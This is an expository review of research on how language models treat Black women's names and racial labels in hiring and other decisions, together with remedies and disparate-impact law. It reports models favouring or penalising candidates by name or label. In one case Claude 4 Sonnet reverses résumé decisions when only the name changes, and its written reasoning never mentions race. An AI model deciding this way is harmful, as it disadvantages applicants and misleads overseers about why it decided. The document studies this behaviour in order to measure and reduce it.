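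In one of the four, Claude Sonnet judged 24 profiles twice with each group's names. It advanced candidates with Black women's names in 31 of 48 decisions (64.6%) and those with white men's names in 24 of 48 (50.0%). The direction matches most of the one-at-a-time hiring audits, but a difference of seven decisions is weak evidence. The test also shows only that the groups differ, not which group is ahead. In another combination that narrowly missed significance, Black men's names scored lowest.

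## What a name signals to a model

Name audits rely on the assumption that decision-makers will infer from a name such as Lakisha Washington that the applicant is a Black woman, and little else. In surveys, most Americans associate such names with Black people, but also with a certain class and age. Language models can infer race from names too, though how often they do depends on the model and the rest of the prompt.

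### How researchers choose names

Researchers usually start with records that link names to race, such as birth certificates or voter files, but a name signals race only if the reader makes the connection. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) reviewed 89 correspondence audits and found that fewer than one in five had tested how people perceived the names. More than a third reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or from a popular list.

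Gaddis asked 7,881 Americans which race or ethnicity they associated with first names taken from New York birth records. They identified Black first names as Black 75% of the time when they saw no surname, 82.5% with a Black surname and 66.5% with a white one. When the surname was Black, more than 95% of respondents identified Tanisha and Jamal as Black, but fewer than 65% did so for Sade and Jasmine.

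People recognised Black women's names as Black less often than Black men's, at 71.9% against 77.3%. This difference can distort a measured interaction between race and gender. Suppose a reader deducts 10 points from an applicant only when they recognise the name as Black. The average penalty would be 7.7 points for Black men and 7.2 for Black women, so the audit would show a positive interaction of about half a point even though the reader penalised recognised names equally. Weak recognition can only shrink a penalty, so it cannot explain GPT-3.5's résumé scores, in which a Black name lowered men's scores and raised women's.

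*Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of the perceived race of 1,000 first names, and ratings of 336 of them on 26 social and personal characteristics. The ratings of these characteristics varied widely even among names of the same race and gender. An audit can therefore get different results from two lists of Black women's names, even if every name on both lists is perceived as Black.

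### Class and age

Two names can signal race equally strongly but signal different social classes. In the New York records, about 92% of children named DaQuan and 92% of those named Jabari had Black mothers. Only 13% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 57% of those who chose Jabari.

In Gaddis's survey, people recognised 92% of the Black names most typical of less educated mothers, but only 60% of those most typical of educated mothers. Lakisha and Tanisha are in the first group, and Nia and Malia are in the second. An auditor who picks the most recognisable Black women's names therefore tends to pick those most strongly associated with low education.

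*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports five surveys with 11,530 respondents, who thought people with Black names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with white names. The education ratings for Latonya and Tanisha, and the income ratings for Lakisha, differed significantly even from the average for Black names.

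Respondents still placed Black names in a lower class than white ones even when told that the person had a high school diploma or a state university degree. An Ivy League degree narrowed the gap considerably but did not close it. A name may therefore still signal class on a résumé that lists the person's education. But the surveys asked people to think about class, which an employer reading a résumé may not do. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers in their experiment inferred class from the names.

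Age is another possible confound. Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, asked 830 Americans to guess the age of a typical person with each of 228 first names. They put Lakisha at 32, Latoya at 35 and Keisha at 27, but Jill at 45 and Anne at 51. For the women's names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, Johfre's figures average about 30 for the Black names and 38 for the white ones. If a model offers younger people lower salaries, some of the apparent racial gap would be due to age. Stating the age in the prompt guards against this. The lawyer in the Stanford audit was 35 in every described version, and Black women's names still drew the lowest offers, so perceived age is unlikely to be the main cause of that gap.

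Johfre found that names signal class only weakly, contrary to Crabtree and colleagues. The findings may have differed because Johfre asked about the education of the person's parents, rather than the person's own education or income. How common a name is also affected how embedding models ranked résumés.

### Whether models recognise the signal

Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, gave models the full names and counties of real voters who had stated their own race when they registered. The Florida sample contained 2,500 voters from each of four groups. The table shows how many Black and white voters each model identified correctly:

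| Model | Black voters | White voters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.7% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.2% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.4% | 88.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 59.3% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.9% | 90.6% |

Like the people in Gaddis's survey, the models recognised white names more reliably than Black ones. Removing first names lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, while removing the county lowered it by only 0.6. These figures combine women and men, so they do not measure how well models recognise Black women's names in particular. The names also came from ordinary voters, and models would probably do better on the distinctive names that auditors choose.

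A model might recall a particular person's race instead of inferring it from the name. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) raises this concern about a similar test on local elected officials, whose names, photographs and race often appear online. The concern matters less for private voters, and not at all for the invented people in most audits.

Some models decline to guess a person's race. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for the race of about 18,000 North Carolina voters. It labelled half of them, and was right about 89% of those. It refused in 21% of cases and answered "Unknown" for most of the other voters it did not label. It gave the "Unknown" answer disproportionately often for older Black voters, which fits Johfre's finding that few names suggest that someone is both older and Black. A refusal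 does not show that a name has no effect. GPT-4 often refused to answer when a prompt stated a person's race, but it still made different offers to people with Black and white names.

Pipal and colleagues' largest test of gender used Chinese names, many of which men and women share. Claude Haiku did not assign a gender to 92% of them, but this is weak evidence of how it interprets a name like Lakisha.

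In an ordinary request for advice, a name is a small part of the text, and models seem to make much less of it. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, wrote requests for medical, legal and salary advice and signalled the user's race in one of four ways. They used a first name, an explicit label, African American English, or an earlier conversation that a Black or white person had had with a chatbot. They then asked each model whether the user was Black, white or of unknown race. This is how often the models recognised a user with a Black cue as Black:

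| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama-3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.1% |
| First name, three lists | 8.6–35.6% | 4.7–11.2% | Near 0% |
| Dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Earlier conversation | Under 2% | Under 2% | Under 2% |

These rates are far below Dasanaike's, partly because the models saw no surname and could answer "Unknown". The low rates may be one reason audits with labels tend to find larger racial gaps than audits with names. If a label changes a score by one point and a model connects the name with Black people a third of the time, the name would change the average score by about a third of a point.

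That calculation assumes that a name affects the answer only when the model would identify the race if asked. This may be false, because a model can respond to the wording of a request without classifying the person who wrote it. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models.

### Whether the effect of a name is an effect of race

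Suppose a model offers Lakisha $100 less than Emily for the same car. An auditor repeats the test with a Black name and a white name that people associate with the same social class, and the gap falls to $40. Researchers would disagree about whether the effect of race is $40 or $100.

The argument for the $40 figure is that a name signals several things at once. Changing Emily to Lakisha changes the seller's apparent class and age as well as her race, so auditors cannot attribute the $100 gap to race alone. The political scientists Sen and Wasow, whom Crabtree and colleagues cite, describe race itself as a "bundle of sticks" that researchers often cannot separate. On this view, auditors should match names on everything except race, or at least stop describing the whole gap as racial.

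Defenders of the $100 figure reply that people may think Lakisha is poor because they think she is Black. In that case, the assumption about class is one way race lowers her offer, and removing it understates the discrimination. Crabtree and colleagues point out that matching names on class isolates race only if perceptions of race do not cause perceptions of class. The legal scholar Kohler-Hausmann objects more fundamentally that an experimenter cannot switch a person's race while leaving the rest of the person unchanged, because the social meanings attached to race are part of what race is.

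Studying a name's race and class signals together also makes practical sense, because employers and models evaluate applicants using names, addresses and schools, not race in isolation. A woman called Lakisha receives the offer her name produces, whatever the reason. Matching names on class can also change which Black women an audit describes, because it may replace Lakisha with Nia.

Crabtree and colleagues write that the class signal is a "feature, not a bug" for some researchers and a bug for others, and they do not choose between the two positions. They think that evidence of discrimination most likely reflects both racial and class bias. The $100 figure better describes what happens to women with such names. The $40 figure is more useful to a developer who wants to know why it happens, though it may leave out part of the racial effect.

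Names can affect human decisions even among people of the same race. In *Does “Jamal” Receive a Harsher Sentence Than “James”?*, Kenthirarajah, Camp and colleagues found that Black men with more stereotypically Black names received longer sentences than other Black men. But Kline, Rose and Walters found no clear sign that employers treated applicants of the same race differently based on their names. How much a particular name matters may therefore depend on the decision.

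There is little direct evidence on how much of the racial gap in language models' decisions is due to class. In the audit by Armstrong and colleagues, which used names balanced for class, GPT-3.5 scored Black and white names almost identically. But Jiafu An and colleagues' much larger résumé audit also found almost no average racial gap in that model, so there is little gap for class to explain. A better test would pair each name with several stated incomes and education levels, and check whether the racial gap shrinks when the prompt gives this information. Auditors can do this far more easily with a model than with an employer, because they can repeat the same request thousands of times.

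### Labels, dialect and other cues

Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts to test whether an audit would give similar results with names, labels or dialect, as it would if all three conveyed the same thing. For each request, they measured how much a cue changed the answer compared with a version without one, then calculated the correlation between the changes from different cues. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match.

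The changes produced by Black names and by explicit Black labels had a correlation of about 0.84. Changes produced by dialect correlated much less with those from the other cues, at about 0.49. Three separate lists of Black names produced changes that correlated at 0.99, but the correlation between Black and white names was also about 0.99, so much of the similarity may come from adding any name at all to the prompt.

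Which group was at a disadvantage also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced clearly opposite racial gaps. An auditor who used only one cue would have reached a different conclusion from the majority of cues about 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. The majority is not necessarily right, and names usually produced gaps close to zero, so some of these conflicting results may reflect very small differences. Even so, the results are strong evidence that a finding about names does not automatically apply to labels or dialect.

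An early study by Hofmann and colleagues, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), drew attention to dialect as a cue. When given texts in African American English and in standard American English, models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Tonneau and colleagues found that dialect still changes newer models' answers, but not always to the speaker's disadvantage. In OLMo 2, dialect raised the average outcome for Black users in two tasks and lowered it in the third.

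Translating a request into a dialect also changes its grammar and vocabulary. Tonneau and colleagues scored each prompt by the school grade needed to understand it, and this score predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. Some of the effect of dialect may therefore come from simpler wording rather than race. Their dialect test did not signal gender, so it gives no result for Black women.

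Explicit labels avoid most of these confounds, but they can make models more careful. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* tested whether names would reveal a bias that labels concealed. It predicted that models would rate pain lower and recommend strong opioids less often for patients with Black names. It found no reliable sign of this, although the prediction was finalized only after some of the results had been seen.

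The wording of a job advertisement can change the effect of a label. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, told six small models to act as recruiters and rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Half the advertisements stressed equal opportunity, and the others used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which can be code for excluding outsiders.

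| Candidate's label | Inclusive advertisement | Coded advertisement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |

The coded advertisements removed an advantage that Black candidates had held. Their ratings fell by more than twice as much as white candidates', which Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe as a penalty, but they had started much higher and were still no lower than white candidates' under the coded wording.

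The result was different when the models played job seekers and rated each persona's interest in applying. Under the coded wording, Black personas averaged 6.88 and white ones 7.42. In a further test that combined race with gender, Black women averaged 6.80 and Black men 6.78, and race and gender did not interact significantly under either wording. This was the study's only test of the interaction. Because it measured interest in a job rather than a recruiter's judgment, it does not contradict the audits in which Black women's résumés did better than the separate race and gender gaps predict.

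According to a study of nine open-weight models cited in the pain audit, the prose of a résumé can reveal demographic identity even without identifying details. A model may therefore still respond to race when an employer hides applicants' names.

### People whom the name lists leave out

Most Black Americans do not have the kind of name auditors use. According to Gaddis, only 18.9% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a first name that Black mothers chose more often than white mothers did. Of the 15 names Black mothers used most, only Isaiah met this standard, and the others included Ashley and Kayla.

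Almost every name audit therefore leaves out Black women with names like Ashley. A model that penalises distinctively Black names might treat such a woman as white, unless it infers her race from the rest of her application. She would also miss any advantage that distinctively Black names bring. If a model lowered the callback rate by 2 percentage points for the 18.9% of Black applicants with distinctive names and left everyone else's unchanged, the average loss among all Black applicants would be about 0.4 points.

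Adding a Black surname only slightly strengthens the signal that a person is Black. When Gaddis combined white first names with Black surnames, 68% of respondents still read the names as white. An audit that signalled race to employers through surnames alone found no discrimination, possibly because employers did not notice the signal.

Johfre's survey also had no women's names that suggested someone both clearly Black and over 40. One of the lists that Tonneau and colleagues used, which ranks names by how strongly they are associated with one race, includes Earnestine and Bettye among its Black women's names. Johfre's respondents put Earnestine at 59 and Bettye at 49, but did not see either as clearly Black. To test how a model treats an older Black woman, an audit has to state her age or race outright.

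Choosing the most distinctive names can also make the comparison group unusual. Another of those lists has 50 names for white women, including Yehudis and Gittel, which are mainly Orthodox Jewish names. A difference in how a model treats Shaquana and Gittel would be weak evidence of how it treats most Black and white women.

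## Where the gaps come from and what reduces them

A language model learns associations with a name from the words around it in training text. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* reports that in ordinary writing, African American names appear near negative words more often than European American names do. Associations like these could explain the penalties some audits found for Black names, but not why many models favour Black applicants. The best evidence on why they do concerns post-training.

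### Associations between names and traits

Researchers measure what a model has learned about names with embedding association tests. The tests use the vectors that represent words inside a model, where words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. An auditor picks two sets of names, X and Y, and two sets of traits, A and B. Each name *w* gets a score:

*s*(*w*) = average cosine similarity to the traits in A − average cosine similarity to the traits in B

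The effect size is the average score in X minus the average score in Y, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, adapted the test to models that give a word a different vector in each sentence. They took sentences containing the names and traits from Reddit comments, ran the test on 10,000 random combinations and pooled the results. For Black women, they used stereotypes that Ghavami and Peplau had collected from people, such as "aggressive", "loud", "confident" and "unfeminine". A positive figure means that the model's associations match the stereotype:

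| Names and traits compared | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women's and white men's names, with stereotypes of each group | 1.24 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Black and white names, with unpleasant and pleasant words | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.19 |

Guo and Caliskan conclude that groups such as Black women face the strongest bias. The table supports this only weakly, because the upper row changes race and gender together and uses traits that people link specifically to those two groups, while the lower row uses general words. The larger figures may only reflect better-chosen traits. In GPT and GPT-2, the predecessors of ChatGPT's models, the association with Black women's names was close to zero.

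They also built a method to pick out traits tied to Black women but not to Black people or women in general. They report an accuracy of 84.7%, against 9.2% for random identification. But only nine of the 98 test words were correct answers, which is where the 9.2% comes from. A method that picked no words would have scored 91%, because it would have classified the other 89 correctly.

*Unequal Representations* (2020) tested for a different pattern in BERT and in GloVe, an older set of word vectors. In both, the vectors for women were implicitly those of white women, and the vectors for Black people were implicitly those of men. The theory of intersectional invisibility describes the same pattern in human thinking. The study measured only vectors, and a pattern in vectors does not necessarily affect decisions.

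### Rejecting a stereotype and still acting on it

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested the outputs of eight chatbots because the vectors inside commercial models are often secret. They first confirmed that GPT-4 passes direct tests of bias. When a question about two people could not be answered from the information given, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. On the 70 yes-or-no scenarios that Anthropic had written for Claude 2.0, GPT-4 said "yes" to 88.5% of people with Black names and 88.9% of those with white names.

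Their own test gives the model a list of words and two labels, and tells it to write one of the labels after each word. The score is

bias = share of the first label's words that fit its stereotype + share of the second label's words that fit its stereotype − 1

A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect match. In one run, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight positive words, such as "joyful", and "black" after all eight negative ones, such as "agony", so its score was 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

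Across all eight models, the average score for the words "black" and "white" was 0.705. When Bai and colleagues replaced those words with names, the average was −0.027, with an interval from −0.062 to 0.007. An earlier, smaller run found a score of 0.32 for names in GPT-4, but the larger run did not reproduce it. The names were surnames such as Johnson and Miller, which are weak signals of race, so the result is poor evidence about a name like Lakisha. Still, it shows that a strong association with a racial label need not extend to names.

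In a second test, on decisions, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It tended to recommend the Black candidate for the secretarial post. When Bai and colleagues repeated their decision tests with one person at a time and a yes-or-no answer, the bias shrank but did not disappear. For favourable assignments, the average yes-to-no ratio was 0.97 for marginalised groups and 0.93 for others. For unfavourable ones, it was 0.85 for marginalised groups and 0.59 for others, so GPT-4 still gave marginalised people the worse roles more readily.

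GPT-4's word associations also predicted its decisions. A rise of one point in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so it may have made decisions to match the word list it had just written. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks mirror each other and may not resemble real decisions. Their hiring test used names of Black men and women, but the published results for men and women are not separated.

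Newer models still make such associations. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) ran a similar test on seven models, pairing names with words from standard Dutch or from Straattaal, a Dutch street language. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 were among the models that linked Straattaal most strongly to the names of people with a migration background. Stating the ethnicity explicitly pushed their scores close to the maximum. Some of this association may reflect accurate knowledge of who speaks Straattaal, which a model could have without treating anyone worse.

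### Models before and after post-training

Developers use post-training partly to suppress prejudice, but it can strengthen stereotyped associations. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that post-trained models made more stereotyped word associations than models without post-training. When the context was ambiguous, the post-trained models did not represent race in their early layers. Sun and colleagues suggest that the safeguards against racism therefore did not activate.

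When a prompt explicitly states race, post-training seems to help Black candidates. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of American employment. They generated 100 candidates for each occupation and made eight versions of each résumé, one for each combination of two races, two sexes, and a reported disability or none. The résumés had no names, but a short block of text stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Each model then made 70,800 choices between two candidates who differed in both qualifications and demographics.

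A regression separated the effects. It predicts the odds of choosing one candidate over the other from the differences between them:

ln(*P*(choose first) / *P*(choose second)) = Σ (effect of each trait × difference in that trait)

All 20 post-trained models favoured women, and 18 favoured Black candidates. In the pooled results for all 20, being a woman raised the odds of selection by 13% and being Black raised them by 8%. Between otherwise identical candidates, a woman would be chosen over a man about 53% of the time, and a Black candidate over a white one about 52% of the time.

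To find out what post-training contributed, Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten post-trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families with the base models they came from. Each pair shares an architecture and the same initial training, so a difference between them should come from post-training. The table converts the published estimates into changes in the odds of selection:

| Difference between candidates | Base models | Post-trained models |
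|---|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | +2.6% | +13.5% |
| Black instead of white | +1.9% | +10.1% |
| One more year of education | +2.2% | +10.2% |
| One more year of work experience | +9.8% | +49.1% |

The advantages for women and for Black candidates both grew about fivefold with post-training. The effect of education also grew more than fourfold, because base models choose almost at random, while post-trained models respond to nearly everything in a résumé. The advantage for Black candidates was equivalent to a little under a year of education before post-training and about a year after it. Most of the fivefold rise therefore comes from models becoming more decisive rather than from a change in how they weigh race and gender against qualifications, though candidates still face the larger gap.

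In this test, the base models already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates, and post-training enlarged that preference. This complicates the idea that post-training reversed a bias against Black names between model generations.

Wang, Shen and Thaler tested the interaction between race and gender, which most hiring audits leave out. In the post-trained models, the interaction was −0.017 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% interval of about −0.040 to 0.007. That is too small to cancel either advantage, so Black women gained from both. For candidates without a disability, the estimates imply that a Black woman would win against an otherwise identical white man 55% of the time (odds about 23% better than even). This is the most precise estimate for Black women in any of the hiring audits with explicit labels.

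There is good reason to doubt that the figure applies to Black women's names. Models often fail to connect a name with a race, and in Claude 2.0 the advantage for Black people faded when names replaced labels. The block of text in these résumés also resembles an equal-opportunity form, and a model may have learned norms about such forms that a name alone would not trigger.

It is less clear what in post-training produces the effect. Olmo 3 is the only family in the study whose training data are fully public. In its safety post-training data, 5.8% of conversations mention gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability, and the shortfall for disability is larger among conversations that advocate equal standing. Post-training also moved Olmo 3's internal representations of gender and race further towards selection than its representation of disability. Of the three groups, post-trained models penalised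 only disabled candidates. This pattern is consistent with models learning to favour groups whose equality their training examples defend, but it is only suggestive because it covers three groups and one family of models.

### Realistic prompts bring the gaps back

Telling a model not to discriminate worked well in the simple scenarios written for Claude 2.0. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether it still works when the prompt is more like one an employer would write. They used real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names and pronouns, and asked for a yes-or-no decision on whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the longest was a three-paragraph statement that rejected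 favouring any group.

In the simple version, four open models showed racial gaps of less than about two percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from a public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Women also gained an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one.

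The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted passages from Meta's text that praise a diversity of voices and might have prompted the models to favour Black candidates. The gaps also appeared with text from General Motors and Palantir.

When the prompt included Meta's details, asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap. The gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates, but it was not visible in the written reasoning. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, citing 20 years of experience and leadership, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly because the background was in government and the military.

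Karvonen and Marks attribute the gaps to realistic context, but the models' stricter standards in that context may explain part of them. In the simple prompts, the four open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates, which left few decisions for a name to change. When the prompts included realistic details, Mistral Small accepted only 40% and Gemma-3 12B 54%. The other two still accepted about 80%, so strictness is unlikely to fully explain the gaps.

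### Editing a model's activations

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers called activations for every fragment of text. Karvonen and Marks reasoned that if race and gender correspond to particular directions in these vectors, they could neutralise them there and not rely on the model to follow an instruction. At each layer, they did the following:

1. They ran the model on synthetic scenarios that differed in race or gender, and averaged the activations for each group.
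2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, divided each entry by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction **u** for race and another for gender.
3. They measured how far each group's average lies along **u** and took the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model judged a real résumé, they moved every activation **v** to that midpoint:

**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**

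with one such correction for race and one for gender. Suppose the average for white names lies at 1 along the race direction and the average for Black names at 3. The midpoint is 2. An activation at 2.8 moves to 2, and so does one at 1.1, while everything at right angles to that direction stays the same.

The edit usually brought the gaps below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, even though the directions came from invented scenarios rather than résumés. Karvonen and Marks describe an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan that removed about half the bias and worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed.

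The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than half a point for two models, 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. With realistic details, it also raised the share of candidates Gemma-3 12B accepted for interview from 53.5% to 67.0% and lowered Mistral Small's from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias. But moving everyone to a midpoint between groups should leave the average rate roughly unchanged, so a rise of 13.5 points suggests that the edit also altered something besides race and gender.

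The evidence has a further gap for Black women. Karvonen and Marks measured race and gender separately and left intersectional bias to later work. Their edit removes one direction for race and one for gender. If a model represents Black women as something other than the sum of the two, the edit could leave part of that representation in place, and that part could still affect decisions. They also tested the edit only where models favoured Black and female candidates. In those cases it takes an advantage away from Black women, and nobody has shown that it would raise a low offer to a seller called Tamika.

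### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on the gaps | What it leaves untouched | Separate result for Black women's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing names | Fails if other details reveal race | Colleges, activities, writing style | None |
| Adding a relevant figure | Nearly removed most gaps in the Stanford audit | Unfairness in the figure itself | Yes |
| Instructing the model | Works in some prompts and fails in others | Gaps that depend on context | None |
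| Editing activations | Below 2.5 points in four open models | Effects specific to a combination of race and gender | None |

Removing names is the easiest remedy for employers, but models may still infer race from other details. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added a line about membership of a college alumni group. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Differences in prestige could also explain this gap, but editing the models to neutralise race shrank it, which is good evidence that they had inferred race. Morehouse is a men's college, so the test provides little evidence about Black women. Employers could also remove the college, though each deletion may remove information relevant to the job.

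Adding a relevant figure is the remedy with the best evidence for Black women's names, because the Stanford audit reported all four groups separately. But in most hiring decisions, no single number comes close to determining the answer.

Instructions are easy to add to a prompt, but they don't work consistently. They eliminated the approval gap in GPT-4 Turbo's mortgage decisions but left the gaps in the Texas teaching audit in place. In Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts, some combinations of model, company and warning still produced gaps of up to 15 points. An employer would have to test the exact prompt it uses and retest it after any change.

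Asking a model to check itself is no more dependable. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT completed one of Bai and colleagues' word lists and immediately identified the bias when asked whether it could be wrong. This is a single example involving a word list rather than a decision. Bai and colleagues ran GPT-4's biased answers through an automated check for harmful content, which flagged almost none of them.

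Editing a model's activations has the strongest results in realistic hiring prompts, but it requires access to the model's internals. A company that uses a commercial chatbot through its ordinary interface would depend on the developer to make the change.

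## Deployed systems and what the law measures

An employer's hiring results depend on factors that a name audit leaves out, such as who applies for each job, what score the employer requires and whether recruiters follow the model's recommendations. Disparate impact law starts from those results, so its measures differ from those in most audits.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Under the four-fifths rule in its guidance, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, 2026). A low ratio can prompt an investigation and support a lawsuit, but it does not by itself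 make the employer's practice illegal.

In this invented example, race and sex each pass but Black women fail:

| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 600 | 300 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 200 | 85 | 42.5% | 0.85 |
| Men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 185 | 46.3% | 0.93 |
| White men | 300 | 150 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 150 | 50% | 1.00 |
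| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 35 | 35% | 0.70 |

The significance test divides the difference between two selection rates by its standard error:

z = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

where *s* is each group's selection rate, *n* its number of applicants, and *p* the selection rate of the two groups together. Comparing Black women with white men gives a difference of 2.6 standard errors, above the threshold of 1.96. If only 20 Black women had applied and the employer had selected seven, the ratio would still be 0.70, but the difference would be 1.3 standard errors and would not count.

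The ratio for Black women can also fail without any interaction between race and sex. If four groups of equal size have selection rates of 50% for white men, 44% for Black men, 44% for white women and 38% for Black women, the race gap and the sex gap add up. The ratios for race and sex are both 0.87, but the ratio for Black women is 0.76.

The ratio depends heavily on how selective the employer is. The callback gap of 3.2 points in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment gives a ratio of 0.67, because employers called back few applicants. Kline and colleagues' gap of 2.1 points gives 0.92. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5 favoured white names by about the same margin but accepted 91% of candidates, so the ratio was about 0.98. A model can therefore show a clear gap in an audit and still pass the four-fifths rule easily.

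### Four million applications

Researchers rarely see real hiring data. Caliskan, quoted by the University of Washington (2025), called access to it "almost impossible". But Bommasani and colleagues obtained data on 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people sent to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, had screened them all.

The screening tool used online games to measure applicants' traits, such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. It was not a language model and did not use names. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. On average, about 58% of applicants did. The company tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

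Across all jobs, the tool recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, because American guidelines assess discrimination job by job. After correction for multiple tests, 82 of the 772 positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black people.

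Pooling results across jobs hides disparities when they favor different groups in different jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each kind of job, and the tool recommends 50 of the white applicants for each. If it recommends 60 Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 35 for finance jobs, the ratio of Black to white recommendation rates is 0.95 overall but 0.70 in finance.

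The summary also says that 26% of Black applicants applied to a position with adverse impact. In the paper, 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 31%.

An appendix reports results for Black women separately:

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
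| White men | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| White women | 58.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Black men | 52.0% | 9.7% | 35.4% |
| Black women | 53.0% | 8.5% | 43.8% |

In the pooled figures, Black women did slightly better than Black men, and the interaction between race and sex was about +1 point. But half of the Black women in the data applied to at least one position with adverse impact against them, compared with 41% of Black men. If the tool had recommended Black women for those positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 7,838 of their applications would have gone forward.

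The higher share for Black women is weak evidence that the tool treated them worse than Black men. That share depends partly on which jobs the women applied for, and large differences are easier to detect in positions with many applicants. The shares for both groups also exceed the 26% for Black applicants overall, probably in part because each is compared with the best of eight groups instead of the best of four. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the disparities for both sexes resemble those for race alone.

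The study is strong evidence that a deployed screening tool can pass when its results are pooled and still fail for particular jobs. But about 60% of applicants did not report their race. The researchers also had no independent measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so they cannot say whether a fairer tool would have served the employers equally well.

### When a person makes the final choice

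Many employers have a person review a tool's recommendations, who could in principle correct for bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 Americans recruited online, who completed 1,526 usable screening tasks. In each task, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified.

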